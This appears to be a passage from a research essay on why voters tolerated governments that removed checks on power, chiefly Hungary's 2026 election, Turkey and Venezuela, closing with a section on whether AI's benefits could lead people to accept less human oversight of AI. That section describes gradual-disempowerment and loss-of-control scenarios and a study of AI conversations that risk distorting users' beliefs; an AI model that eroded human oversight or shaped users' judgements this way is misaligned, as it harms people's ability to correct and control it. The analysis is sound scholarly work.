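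Fidesz also lost control of what the campaign was about. Political Capital found that the party first promoted its record and its new benefits, then talked about them less because they had not changed people's view of conditions at home. It then warned that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, but the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Political Capital set out to study communication, so it covers other causes less, but it accepts that propaganda failed partly because it contradicted people's daily experience.

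### What people said afterwards

Between 15 and 20 April, Medián asked Hungarians to explain in their own words why the election had turned out as it did. Corruption was the most common answer, given by 49 percent, while 19 percent cited worsening living standards and 15 percent cited lies, according to Daily News Hungary.

This is weak evidence of what caused the defeat. Medián asked people to explain the national result, so many of them were guessing about other voters' motives. They had also just heard the winner talk constantly about corruption during the campaign, followed by several days of news coverage explaining the result. Someone who left Fidesz because of food prices might still answer "corruption", particularly if she thought she was poorer because money had been stolen.

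When Medián asked what the new government should deal with first, however, healthcare led, followed by the economy. Corruption may therefore have been the most familiar explanation for the result without being the problem that affected people most.

A survey taken before the result avoids some of these difficulties, because respondents could not have been adjusting their answers to fit the outcome. Good Authority's *The end of Viktor Orbán’s ‘Hungarian model’?* (2026) reports that the political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches questioned 2,400 people online between 28 March and 11 April. They were particularly dissatisfied with the economy, corruption, healthcare and education, though the survey does not show which complaint changed votes either. Pop-Eleches adds that Tisza's message was much like those of the opposition campaigns that had failed since 2014, which again suggests that the messenger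 made the difference.

None of the leading answers in Medián's survey concerned the courts or the constitution. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, calls the election a choice between democracy and autocracy. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) concludes more cautiously that voters seem to have punished Orbán for economic failure, corruption and his quarrel with the EU, without clearly rejecting his way of governing. The surveys fit the second view better. Many Hungarians had stopped supporting the government, but they may still have accepted weak checks on its power.

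### When contracts for friends became a grievance

Corruption in Hungary predated the 2026 election. Businessmen close to Orbán had been winning large state contracts for years, and Fidesz still won two-thirds majorities in 2018 and 2022. If voters cared more about corruption in 2026, something other than the existence of corruption must have changed.

People may have tolerated favours for the elite while their own incomes were rising and come to resent them once incomes stalled. The tentative result on corruption in Hazama's Turkish survey gives this some support. Magyar also connected the two complaints directly. Tisza promised to pay for better hospitals and schools partly with money it would recover from corrupt deals and partly with the frozen EU funds.

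If this is right, patronage can lose a government votes when it most needs them. Contracts may keep newspaper owners loyal in good years, but when the economy is doing badly, everyone else is more likely to resent the money spent on them.

But other things changed at the same time. In early 2024 Hungarians learned that the president, a Fidesz politician, had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. The news damaged the party's claim to defend families. Magyar then made accusations of corruption that were more believable because he was a former insider. To separate these causes, researchers would need to have followed the same voters since before 2022 and checked whether those whose finances worsened most also became angriest about corruption.

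### Poor villages that stayed with Fidesz

Messing and Durst spent election day in a village in northern Hungary with a large Roma population. They saw a local contractor parked outside the polling station, checking a list of voters, and saw people go on to a sports field where money changed hands. They report that across Hungary's 3,155 settlements, Fidesz did better where more residents had at most eight years of schooling.

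These are some of the people inflation hurt most, so if they had supported the government only because their incomes were rising, they should have been among the first to leave. Dependence on local officials explains their loyalty better, because a family that gets work, medicine or credit through the mayor needs him even more when prices rise. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also received credible reports of pressure on Roma and other vulnerable voters through public works jobs and social services (*Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, 2026).

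Messing and Durst give equal attention to another explanation, propaganda. People with little schooling watched a lot of state television, and many believed that a Tisza government would send young Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. Tisza did well in some poor places where its activists had reached people with other information, which suggests that propaganda mattered. It also won where local business owners did not depend on the mayor, which suggests that patronage mattered too. But the evidence for both comes from limited fieldwork in a single county.

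The pattern has other possible causes. In a pooled sample of 5,000 people, Medián found that age influenced party choice most, followed by education, while where people lived was becoming less important. Places where residents have little schooling often have many elderly people, and pensioners favoured Fidesz even though mayors could not stop their pensions.

Dependence on patronage also failed to protect Fidesz across most of the countryside. Tisza won nearly every district in Szabolcs and Borsod, two poor north-eastern counties where Fidesz had been strong. Patronage may keep a small village voting for Fidesz when the mayor controls most of the jobs, but such villages have too few voters to carry a district.

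### How voters could still remove the government

Maduro also lost his majority because of economic decline, but he stayed in office. In Hungary, officials counted the votes properly, and Orbán conceded on election night. ODIHR's observers rated voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and rated virtually every count positively.

The campaign was unfair. ODIHR describes biased public broadcasting, government advertising that repeated Fidesz's slogans, and new benefits that the government promoted during the campaign. Fidesz had also abolished limits on campaign spending.

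Unlike Erdoğan's government, Orbán's never jailed its main rival. A prosecutor tried to charge Magyar with a minor offence, but the European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity. Fidesz had no power to remove this check. Végh argues in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that large-scale fraud or repression would also have been very costly for a country that depends on foreign investment. Fidesz may also have seen no need for such measures. Political Capital concludes that the party's leaders believed the friendly polls that showed them winning.

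The electoral system Fidesz had designed then worked against it. Voters choose 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the rules for the remaining seats give the winning party a further bonus. These rules had favoured Fidesz while its opponents were divided. In 2026 several smaller parties stood aside, and only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990.

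Scheppele also blames the unequal size of the districts, writing that some city districts had three times as many voters as rural ones. But after the government redrew the boundaries in 2024, ODIHR found no district more than 22 percent above or below the average. The winner-takes-all rule therefore magnified Tisza's victory the most.

If parties had received seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had fewer than 110. That would have been enough to govern but well short of the 133 it needed to change the constitution and the laws that protect Fidesz's appointees. The terms of the seven elected members of the National Election Commission, for example, run until September 2031 unless parliament changes the law (Hispán 2026, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*).

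## Material benefits compared with media control and polarization

Fidesz handed out new benefits before both the 2022 and 2026 elections but won the first and lost the second, so benefits alone cannot explain how Hungarians voted. Two other common explanations for why people support governments that remove checks on their power are media control and affective polarization, which means dislike and distrust of opposing parties' supporters.

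### Why the causes are hard to separate

A voter who tells a pollster that the economy is doing well and that she will vote for the government may be rewarding it for growth. She may also have got her view of the economy from state television, or she may judge the economy more favorably because her party is in power.

Before Turkey's 2023 election, the state channel TRT gave Erdoğan's campaign 32 hours of coverage and his main challenger 32 minutes, according to Carothers and Hartnett. Someone who relied on TRT would have heard far more from Erdoğan, who was giving out free gas, than from his challenger, who blamed him for inflation. Party loyalty also affects how voters see the economy. When the nationalist MHP allied itself with Erdoğan, its voters' opinion of the economy improved much more than other people's.

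Hajnal (2024) points out in *Popular autocrats* that loyalty also influences which news people watch and which friends they talk to, and that both then influence how people judge the government. In the simple voting rule, one evening's news could raise the gain a voter expects, bring her closer to the ruling party and lower the weight she puts on a violation.

Experiments can separate the causes of support because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. If the people who read about a generous leader are otherwise like those who read about a stingy one, any difference in their answers must come from the leader's generosity.

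### Imaginary leaders in Hungary

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each person many pairs of imaginary candidates, vary several of the candidates' features at random, and ask which candidate in each pair the person prefers. Suppose candidates who respect the courts win 60 percent of their pairings and those who attack the courts win 40 percent. Attacking the courts then lowers a candidate's win rate by 20 percentage points.

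The same data can show whether a benefit makes people more tolerant. If candidates who offer no payments lose 20 points for attacking the courts, but those who offer payments lose only 10, the payments have made people somewhat more tolerant of the attack. If both lose 20 points, payments may still win votes, but people are not accepting the attack in return for them.

Wunsch and Gessler (2023), in *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?*, ran such an experiment in Hungary between December 2021 and January 2022, about three months before Fidesz won another two-thirds majority. They showed each of 1,829 people ten pairs of political leaders. The leaders differed in age, sex, attitude to Hungarian culture, idea of what democracy is for, and plans for economic recovery, which could be direct payments to citizens, public investment or less bureaucracy. Some leaders thought judges should review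 new laws, some thought judges should not interfere with laws that had strong government support, and some wanted to remove judges who got in the government's way.

Respondents were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose a leader who wanted to remove judges than one who supported judicial review. No other feature affected their choice as much. The leaders' economic plans made almost no difference to it, and none of the plans significantly reduced the penalty for wanting to remove judges. Respondents liked leaders who promised to protect traditional culture, but that promise didn't significantly reduce the penalty either.

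Wunsch and Gessler expected Orbán's support to be a "mosaic" in which different groups overlooked violations for different reasons, and they found some signs of this. Poorer respondents preferred direct payments to public investment by about 6 points more than better-off respondents did, and penalised the removal of judges by about 3 points less. Religious respondents cared more about traditional values than others did, and slightly less about judicial independence.

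These differences are small, and every group still rejected leaders who would remove judges. The differences also don't show that voters accepted the removal of judges in return for payments. A poor voter may like payments and also care a little less about judges, even if the payments didn't change her view of judges. Showing an exchange would require testing whether poorer people became more tolerant of removing judges specifically when a leader offered payments, but the comparisons between groups looked at each feature separately.

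In a survey, people rejected imaginary leaders who would remove checks on their power, yet they kept electing Orbán. One reason may be that the imaginary leaders said openly what they would do to judges, whereas Orbán usually defended his changes by pointing to similar rules in other countries. Unfair elections also made opposition votes count for less.

Wunsch and Gessler also gave the imaginary leaders no party labels, because labels can overshadow the leaders' other traits. Fidesz voters may have objected to a stranger who wanted to remove judges but trusted Orbán to do it, or feared the opposition more. When asked directly about removing judges and limiting judicial review, Fidesz supporters rated both ideas a full point higher on a seven-point scale than supporters of left-wing parties did. Polarization could explain this gap, but so could pro-government media that had persuaded Fidesz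 voters that the judges deserved it.

### How much money for free elections?

The Hungarian experiment compared kinds of economic policy rather than amounts of money. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, estimated the monetary value people place on democracy by asking about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies. The societies differed in whether they had free elections and public health insurance, how equal they were, and how much the respondent would earn.

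Dividing the effect of elections by the effect of income gives the value of elections in terms of income. Suppose free elections raise people's rating of a society by 2 points, and extra income equal to the average income raises it by 1 point. Free elections are then worth twice the average income, so a person on the average income would have to earn three times as much to make up for not having them.

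The table gives the extra income that would make up for losing each feature, as a percentage of the country's average income.

| Feature lost | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

In Brazil, France and the United States, about three quarters of people would choose a society with free elections over an otherwise identical one without them. Adserà and colleagues estimate that incomes would have to be about five times as high in the society without elections before a majority in Brazil or France preferred it, and about six times as high in the United States. Public services were more persuasive in France, where a slight majority would give up elections for a society with public health insurance and rewards for effort if the democratic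 alternative had neither.

The personal incomes offered to respondents ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, never triple, so the higher prices are based on the assumption that each extra euro matters as much as the last. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the real price would be higher. But it could also be lower, because respondents gave up no actual money when they refused a hypothetical pay rise.

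Countries differ more widely than these three do. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) repeated the experiment in eight countries in 2025 and added personal safety to the list of features. The average American would give up free elections only for at least twice the country's average income, while the average respondent in urban China would do so for about a quarter of China's average income. Free elections raised the chance that people chose a society by more than 25 percentage points in Argentina, Mexico and the United States, but by at most 10 points in China and India.

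Chinese respondents have never chosen their national government, and some may have been cautious about praising elections in a survey. Neither explanation works well for India, which has held competitive elections for decades. Income and safety mattered about equally everywhere, so the material benefits people would accept in exchange for democracy seem to vary mainly with how much they value elections.

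These experiments measure how much money people would need to accept losing free elections altogether, and neither covers Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela or Russia. Adserà and colleagues argue from their 2023 results that leaders who violate central democratic rules should find it hard to keep their voters, which would cast doubt on the usual account of backsliding. But Erdoğan and Orbán never asked anyone to give up elections. A voter who would refuse to give them up for triple pay might still accept a new way of appointing judges for much less, or for nothing, if she expects to be able to vote the government out later.

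### Who will hold the new powers?

Turkey's strong presidency gave voters a different reason to accept weaker checks. The new powers would go to whoever won the next election, so they appealed to people who expected their side to win and were dangerous to everyone else.

Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt (2022), in *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, tested this a week before the June 2018 presidential election, when the opposition was campaigning unexpectedly well. They gave respondents different information about Erdoğan's chances of winning and checked whether they changed their earlier opinion of the new system.

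In Turkey, at least 10 percent of voters changed their view of the strong presidency depending on who they thought would win it. Some opposition supporters began to favour it when they thought their candidate might win, and some government supporters cooled towards it when Erdoğan looked less safe. Şaşmaz and colleagues call this "elastic support". The true share may be higher, because the information voters received about the race was only a mild nudge. A tenth of voters is a lot for a change that passed with 51 percent in 2017, so a leader has good reason to seem unbeatable.

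People were more likely to change their minds if they felt a greater social distance from the other side's supporters or worried about who would manage the economy after Erdoğan. Dislike of the other side mattered more than worry about the economy.

The researchers could randomly assign information about the election, but not people's hatreds or worries, and dislike of the opposition may itself make people expect it to ruin the economy. The comparison between these two motives is therefore less certain than the finding that expectations of victory matter.

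The economic worry also differs from gratitude for a benefit, because it is about competence and can be felt by people who have received nothing from the government. It resembles the fear of the next government that Esen and Gumuscu describe, but the AKP supporters in their account fear that the opposition would take away their aid, not that it would manage the economy badly.

### Censorship and approval across countries

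Experiments with news are harder to run because researchers cannot easily change what a whole country watches for years. Most evidence about media therefore comes from comparing places.

*The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (Guriev and Treisman 2020) used Gallup surveys from more than 140 countries between 2006 and 2016, which asked people whether they approved of how their country's leaders were doing their job. Economic performance affected approval in both autocracies and democracies, and people's views of the economy followed real conditions, though not perfectly. Autocrats also benefited when people felt safer, while elected leaders in democracies did not.

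Approval was higher in autocracies that censored the media and internet covertly, but lower where citizens recognised the censorship. The link was strongest in regimes that *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) describes as relying on seeming competent rather than on terror. These rulers use propaganda, and bribe or silence the well-informed people who could contradict it.

This is good evidence that media control and economic performance both matter, but it is less clear how much of the link between censorship and approval is causal. Critics of a government are more likely to notice its censorship, so low approval could lead people to notice censorship. If noticing censorship does reduce approval, that helps explain why governments such as Turkey's and Hungary's let friendly businessmen buy critical outlets instead of banning them.

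### The closing of RCTV

Chávez censored opposition television openly. When RCTV lost its licence in May 2007, a pro-government channel replaced it overnight. Another opposition channel, Globovisión, stayed on the air, but only parts of the country could receive it. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, used this geographic difference in reception to study how opposition television affected support for Chávez.

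According to Nielsen ratings data, the channel that replaced RCTV had a smaller audience than RCTV, while Globovisión's audience grew where people could receive it. Election results then moved against Chávez in those places relative to places that had lost all opposition television. Knight and Tribin estimate that the switch to uncensored channels substantially reduced support for Chávez.

All these places were in the same oil-rich country under the same president, so neither the oil price nor national spending can explain the gap by itself. The comparison would mislead if something else had changed more in places with a signal, for instance if the 2007 food shortages had been worse there. It also measures only the difference between the two kinds of place, so it can't show whether support fell in one or rose in the other.

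Even so, the result suggests that closing a single channel can backfire when people can switch to another. Censorship protects a government better when it removes every popular alternative. The result also makes the December 2007 referendum harder to interpret as a judgement on the missions, because many voters were watching more opposition news than before.

### Hungarians' own finances and the national economy

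Hungary's tax reform was an unusual chance to test whether people reward a government for their own gains or for the state of the whole economy. Between 2011 and 2013, Orbán's government replaced a tax system that had several rates with one that had a single rate and generous allowances for children. Well-paid parents of large families gained most, while low earners with one child or none paid more.

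Hajnal calculated how the reform changed the tax rates of 2,714 people who answered the European Social Survey between 2010 and 2016. The yearly changes ranged from a cut of about 25 percentage points to an increase of 8. If people judged the government by their own finances, those whose tax rates fell should have become more satisfied with it, and those whose rates rose less satisfied.

Neither happened to any measurable extent. The estimates suggest that even a ten-point tax cut raised satisfaction with the government by no more than about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the survey recorded only income brackets and Hajnal had to estimate each household's tax from them.

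Opinions of the national economy, by contrast, predicted support better than anything else in the study. Among people with the same party loyalty, each extra point of satisfaction with the economy went with 0.58 points more satisfaction with the government. Someone who rated the economy 6 instead of 3 would therefore be about 1.7 points more satisfied with the government, which is more than the 1.3-point gap between Fidesz supporters and people with no party. Satisfaction with schools and healthcare also predicted support, but much less strongly.

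Supporters of a government may praise the economy out of loyalty, so Hajnal repeated the analysis with people who felt close to no party. The link between opinions of the economy and support for the government was just as strong, which makes it unlikely that partisanship explains all of it. But people without a party also watch pro-government television, and cheerful people may rate both the economy and the government highly. The survey did not measure what people had learned from the media, so Hajnal's conclusion that opinions of the economy cause support is probably too strong.

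The finding about taxes agrees with the evidence from Russia in 2009, where people who had recently lost their jobs were no less likely to support the government. Other personal benefits may still win support, since people may be less grateful for a tax cut on a payslip than for a payment with the government's name on it.

### Poland's backsliding after strong growth

Carothers and Hartnett raise a different objection to economic explanations. Poland's economy had done very well before voters elected the Law and Justice party in 2015, and the party then attacked the courts. Poverty had been falling there, as it had in nine of the twelve backsliding countries they studied. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn before the elections in question.

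They dispute the idea that voters turn to antidemocratic leaders because democracy has failed to make them better off. Poland is a good counterexample, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that benefits win support. Law and Justice won partly by promising new government benefits to carefully chosen groups, and Poles could be doing well and still want more.

Poland makes it harder to argue that growth protects checks on power, or that countries lose those checks only in bad times. If growth wins votes for whoever is in power, Poland's growth should have helped the government that lost in 2015. Carothers and Hartnett also point to voters' vague desire for change, which income measures would not capture.

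Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. Its attacks on democracy, like those of Donald Trump in the United States and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, did little to put off core supporters but drove away voters who had only given it a try. They also brought more opponents to the polls. Leaders can therefore lose support by removing checks, but mostly among voters with weak party loyalties.

### When the causes reinforce each other

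Strong evidence from many countries shows that a good economy wins support for leaders. There is much less evidence that it makes people accept weaker checks on those leaders. Wunsch and Gessler looked directly for people trading checks for economic benefits and did not find this in the population as a whole. There is better evidence that dislike of the other political side leads people to accept weaker checks, though much of it comes from one experiment in Turkey. Control of the media clearly helps leaders stay popular, but Knight and Tribin's study and the cross-country surveys measured approval and votes, not attitudes to checks.

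Polarization can make modest benefits decisive by reducing the number of people a government has to persuade. Suppose that 45 of every 100 voters would always support the government, 45 would never support it, and 10 are undecided. The government needs just over 5 of the undecided voters to win. If each side had only 30 committed voters, it would need more than 20 of the other 40. A pension bonus that wins over a few voters in every hundred could decide the election in the first case, but probably not in the second.

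Distrust of the opposition can also make people more afraid of losing their benefits. Özel and Yıldırım linked this fear to support for Turkey's strong presidency. A government that controls the media can spread the fear and keep the opposition's denials off the air.

Growth, in turn, makes propaganda easier to believe. In 2026, by contrast, high prices and hospital queues contradicted Fidesz's campaign.

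The three causes therefore have the strongest combined effect when the economy has done well in recent memory, few people see critical news, and voters cannot imagine supporting the other side. Magyar weakened the last condition in 2026 by appealing to conservatives as a fellow conservative.

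## Whether benefits from AI could win acceptance of less human oversight

AI could let governments and companies offer people far more than an extra monthly pension. If it raises household incomes and makes medical care and legal advice more plentiful, people may care less whether anyone can still check what AI is doing. No country has had enough of these benefits to test this idea, so the evidence comes from theory, surveys and comparison with governments that removed checks on their power.

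### Human oversight and gradual disempowerment

Human oversight of AI is people's practical ability to inspect, correct or stop what AI systems do. If a system rejects a woman's disability claim, oversight means an official can find out why, reverse the decision and switch the system off if it keeps making the same mistake. A legal right of appeal is little help to her if the office no longer employs anyone who understands the rules.

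Human oversight of AI overlaps with checks on government. A court that orders a ministry to stop using a faulty AI system is overseeing the AI and checking the government. But a government could keep full control of its AI while citizens lose control of the government, so it matters who oversees the AI.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts it with a sudden seizure of power by AI systems. People can depend heavily on AI without losing this influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of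 what they care about without directly controlling AI, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane.

### Why a state might stop responding to its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people both because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of economic output for over a century. A government that wants a productive economy therefore has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, even if it does not care about them.

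AI could weaken that reason in several parts of the state. If AI systems did most work, taxes on the profits from AI could replace taxes on wages. If they also did the work of police officers and soldiers, a government would no longer have to worry that its forces might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to follow or challenge without AI's help.

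Civil servants can restrain a leader too, for instance by refusing to falsify figures. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn that a perfectly obedient bureaucracy run by AI would let leaders get around such human checks.

Kulveit and colleagues think life might look good during much of this change. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even get richer, while AI systems make a growing share of economic and political decisions. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Crime falls and public services improve, so few people have an obvious reason to complain.

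The strength of this argument depends on whether governments respond to people more because they need their work and taxes or because they fear losing elections. Rentier theory is a similar claim about oil states, but the evidence for it is much better for dictatorships that stayed dictatorships than for democracies that lost checks on their governments' power. AI might have a stronger effect than oil, because a ruler with oil money still needs people willing to work as soldiers and clerks, and AI might do some of those jobs.

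### How the intelligence curse differs from a purchase

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, also start from oil states. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Governments and companies would then gain little from educating or training workers whom nobody will employ.

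Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse would be government revenue coming to resemble that of resource-rich states. Company taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. This is a crude sign, because Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse.

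The intelligence curse predicts that the powerful will stop investing in people, but a government that buys acquiescence has to keep paying for it. People whom a government neglects may lose their influence without being paid to give it up.

Both could still happen in the same country, because investing in people is different from paying them. A school raises what a child will later earn and pay in tax, while a monthly payment keeps her parents content now. A government that no longer needs the child's work might close the school and continue the payment. It might also stop paying once people can no longer resist, a risk voters already face when they give up checks on power in return for material gains.

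### When it would still pay to pay

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. The Intelligence Curse repeats their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

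Put simply, a ruler who cares only about power gains from paying people if

fall in the risk of losing power × value of staying in power > cost of the payments.

As an invented example, suppose that staying in power is worth 1,000 to a ruler and that payments to keep public support cost 50. If the payments lower the risk of losing power from 20 to 5 percent, they are worth 150, so the ruler makes them. If AI surveillance lowers the risk to 4 percent without payments and 1 percent with them, the payments are worth only 30. The ruler then stops making them because they cost more than they are worth.

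But AI might also make the benefits cheaper. If the same standard of living cost the ruler only 10 to provide, the ruler would again have reason to pay for it. Cheaper benefits would therefore counteract the effect of surveillance, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Repression also does not always replace payments. In Desai and colleagues' study of authoritarian bargains, governments that spent more on their armies also spent more on welfare.

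Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect people for long. A ruler who has bought peace can return to repression later, and drones and better surveillance could make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. The formula supports the same conclusion, since leaders who can lose a fair election have the strongest reason to keep paying. Voters who accept unfair elections in return for AI benefits would therefore put those benefits at risk.

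A company might provide benefits because it needs customers and the goodwill of politicians who could regulate it, rather than the votes of a majority. It would usually offer free or cheap services rather than cash. It has good reason to continue while users bring in money or could leave for a rival, but less reason if most of its income comes from governments and other companies.

Some owners and rulers might share the gains from AI because they think it is right, or because the law requires it. People could then receive benefits without anyone wanting less oversight in return.

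### What carries over from elected governments

Voters often reward a government for growth it did not cause, as Russians did in the 2000s. A government in office when AI raises incomes could expect similar support. In Turkey, the ruling party won majorities because of growth and later used them to remove checks on its power. An AI boom could also re-elect a government that then relaxes the rules on AI, even though voters had not agreed to less oversight in return for growth.

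Earlier booms usually brought jobs as well as income. Growth from AI could come with widespread job losses, and voters may not reward governments for it as they did before, even if transfers replace their lost wages.

Broad transfers would not make individuals afraid to vote for the opposition, because they would receive the money however they voted. The transfers could still turn people against oversight. Hungary's government used a dispute over popular energy price cuts to limit what courts could review. An AI regulator that made a cheap medical service slower or more expensive could become just as unpopular. But an opposition party could promise the same payments along with stricter oversight, much as Tisza promised to keep the country's pension bonuses.

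AI could also make it easier to win support with benefits that officials can withdraw. A Hungarian mayor who wanted to check people's loyalty needed helpers who knew the village. A government with access to payment records and private messages could use AI to estimate the loyalty of millions of people. In 2004, Venezuela's government judged loyalty more crudely, using its database of people who had signed petitions against Chávez. Access to AI might itself become such a benefit, for example if people need an account to work or see a doctor.

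The same technology could protect people from local officials. If a system awarded public jobs by published rules, a mayor could not give them only to supporters. But someone outside the government would have to be able to check that the system followed those rules, so this protection would depend on oversight.

Revenue from AI would resemble oil revenue if it came from a few companies that employed few people. But much oil is sold to foreign buyers, and AI companies may sell many of their services at home. As long as ordinary people are important customers, companies and tax collectors have a reason to want them to have money. Drago and Laine think this might not last, because companies and governments trading with one another could eventually make up much of the economy.

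AI might make governments dependent on business owners, rather than the reverse. Erdoğan's government could threaten the Doğan group because the group needed the government more than the government needed its newspapers. A ministry that runs its tax system on one company's AI might be in the weaker position. Lazar and Cuéllar expect AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, to give a few companies unprecedented leverage over the state. The ministry's position would depend largely on whether it could quickly switch to another supplier.

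### Giving up oversight without being paid

In Hungary, the same party handed out the benefits and removed the checks. With AI, there might be no single actor doing both. Thousands of offices, companies and households could each stop checking AI's work for their own reasons, and together they could lose the ability to check it without anyone having intended that.

If one insurer has staff check every claim, which takes two days, and its rival lets an AI system pay within two minutes, customers may leave the first insurer even if they have no opinion about oversight. Kulveit and colleagues think such competition would push out companies that kept strict human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes people losing control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

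The customer has agreed to this exchange only in a loose sense. She gets a faster payment in return for less human checking, but she may not know about the reduced checking, and nobody has asked her to consent to what happens if every insurer does the same.

People also hand over personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to find those that might lead users to false beliefs, judgements that were not really their own or actions against their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its replies word for word. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

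The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of them daily. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

People may therefore like an exchange that weakens their control over their own decisions. But users gave these ratings before they could know how things would turn out, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The study also concerns personal choices, so it cannot show that the same people would want AI to make government decisions. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else is not always harmful, and that losing a skill need not matter if people can still act on what they value.

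AI's benefits also differ in that they might not run out. Economic trouble gave voters in Venezuela in 2015, Turkey in 2024 and Hungary in 2026 a reason to turn against their governments. The Intelligence Curse points out that a country cannot run out of AI the way it can run out of oil. If services kept improving, people might never face an economic shock that makes them question who is in charge.

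This probably overstates how secure the benefits would be. AI depends on chips and electricity, and competition could push down its price and the profits that governments hope to tax. People may also start to take AI's benefits for granted, as they can with a pension rise. Governments have lost support over corruption and poor hospitals, which higher incomes do not necessarily fix.

### What people say about AI and what they do

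Americans say they want human control over AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too fast".

About 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to give high priority to economic growth, but only about half wanted it to give high priority to technological innovation.

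These answers don't show what people would accept in return for less control, because the poll covered each priority in a separate question. If someone wants both growth and human control, her answers don't show which she would give up if a politician made her choose. An experiment like the ones on free elections could measure this tradeoff by varying how much extra income a hypothetical AI policy offers and how much human control it leaves.

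Many people use AI despite their worries. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Sharma and colleagues. In the American poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60, yet earlier AP-NORC research found that young adults led in adopting AI.

Someone can use AI every day and still vote for strict rules on it without being a hypocrite, because if she stopped, she would lose its help and have almost no effect on how fast it develops. People also seem more cautious about relying on AI in politics. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

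Some people may go along because they feel powerless. One truck driver told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to take over his route and that he could do nothing to control AI. Voters who feel this way would have little chance to show it when they vote if no party offered a clear alternative. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, come closer to testing whether people would accept less human oversight in return for AI's benefits. They had about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions of how the government handled taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description randomly showed people doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with those benefits and a drawback. The drawback was that the government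 would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could easily see how the AI reached them.

| What people read | Result |
|---|---|
| People do the work | Average trust in government is 3.21, and sense of lost control is 4.14 out of 7 |
| AI does it, with clear benefits | Trust rises to 3.71, but the sense of lost control also rises, by 0.36 |
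| Benefits plus the risk of dependence | Trust falls below the level for human staff, and the sense of lost control rises to 5.43 |

When the descriptions mentioned dependence, 82 percent of people felt a loss of control, compared with 45 percent when human staff did the work. Between 66 and 71 percent of people who read about one of the drawbacks wanted the government to use less AI.

The benefits raised trust, but not enough to make people accept the loss of control once they read about it. If this also happens outside surveys, people may accept AI in government only as long as they don't notice what they are giving up. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because early gains lead to wider use of AI, which makes the drawbacks more obvious and turns people against it.

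The experiment probably overstates how strong that reaction would be in practice. It included no paragraph about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be slow, biased and hard to challenge. Respondents also gave up nothing by rejecting AI, whereas a family that had received its welfare payments on time from an AI system for five years might be less willing to go back to human officials.

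### The case that people would keep control

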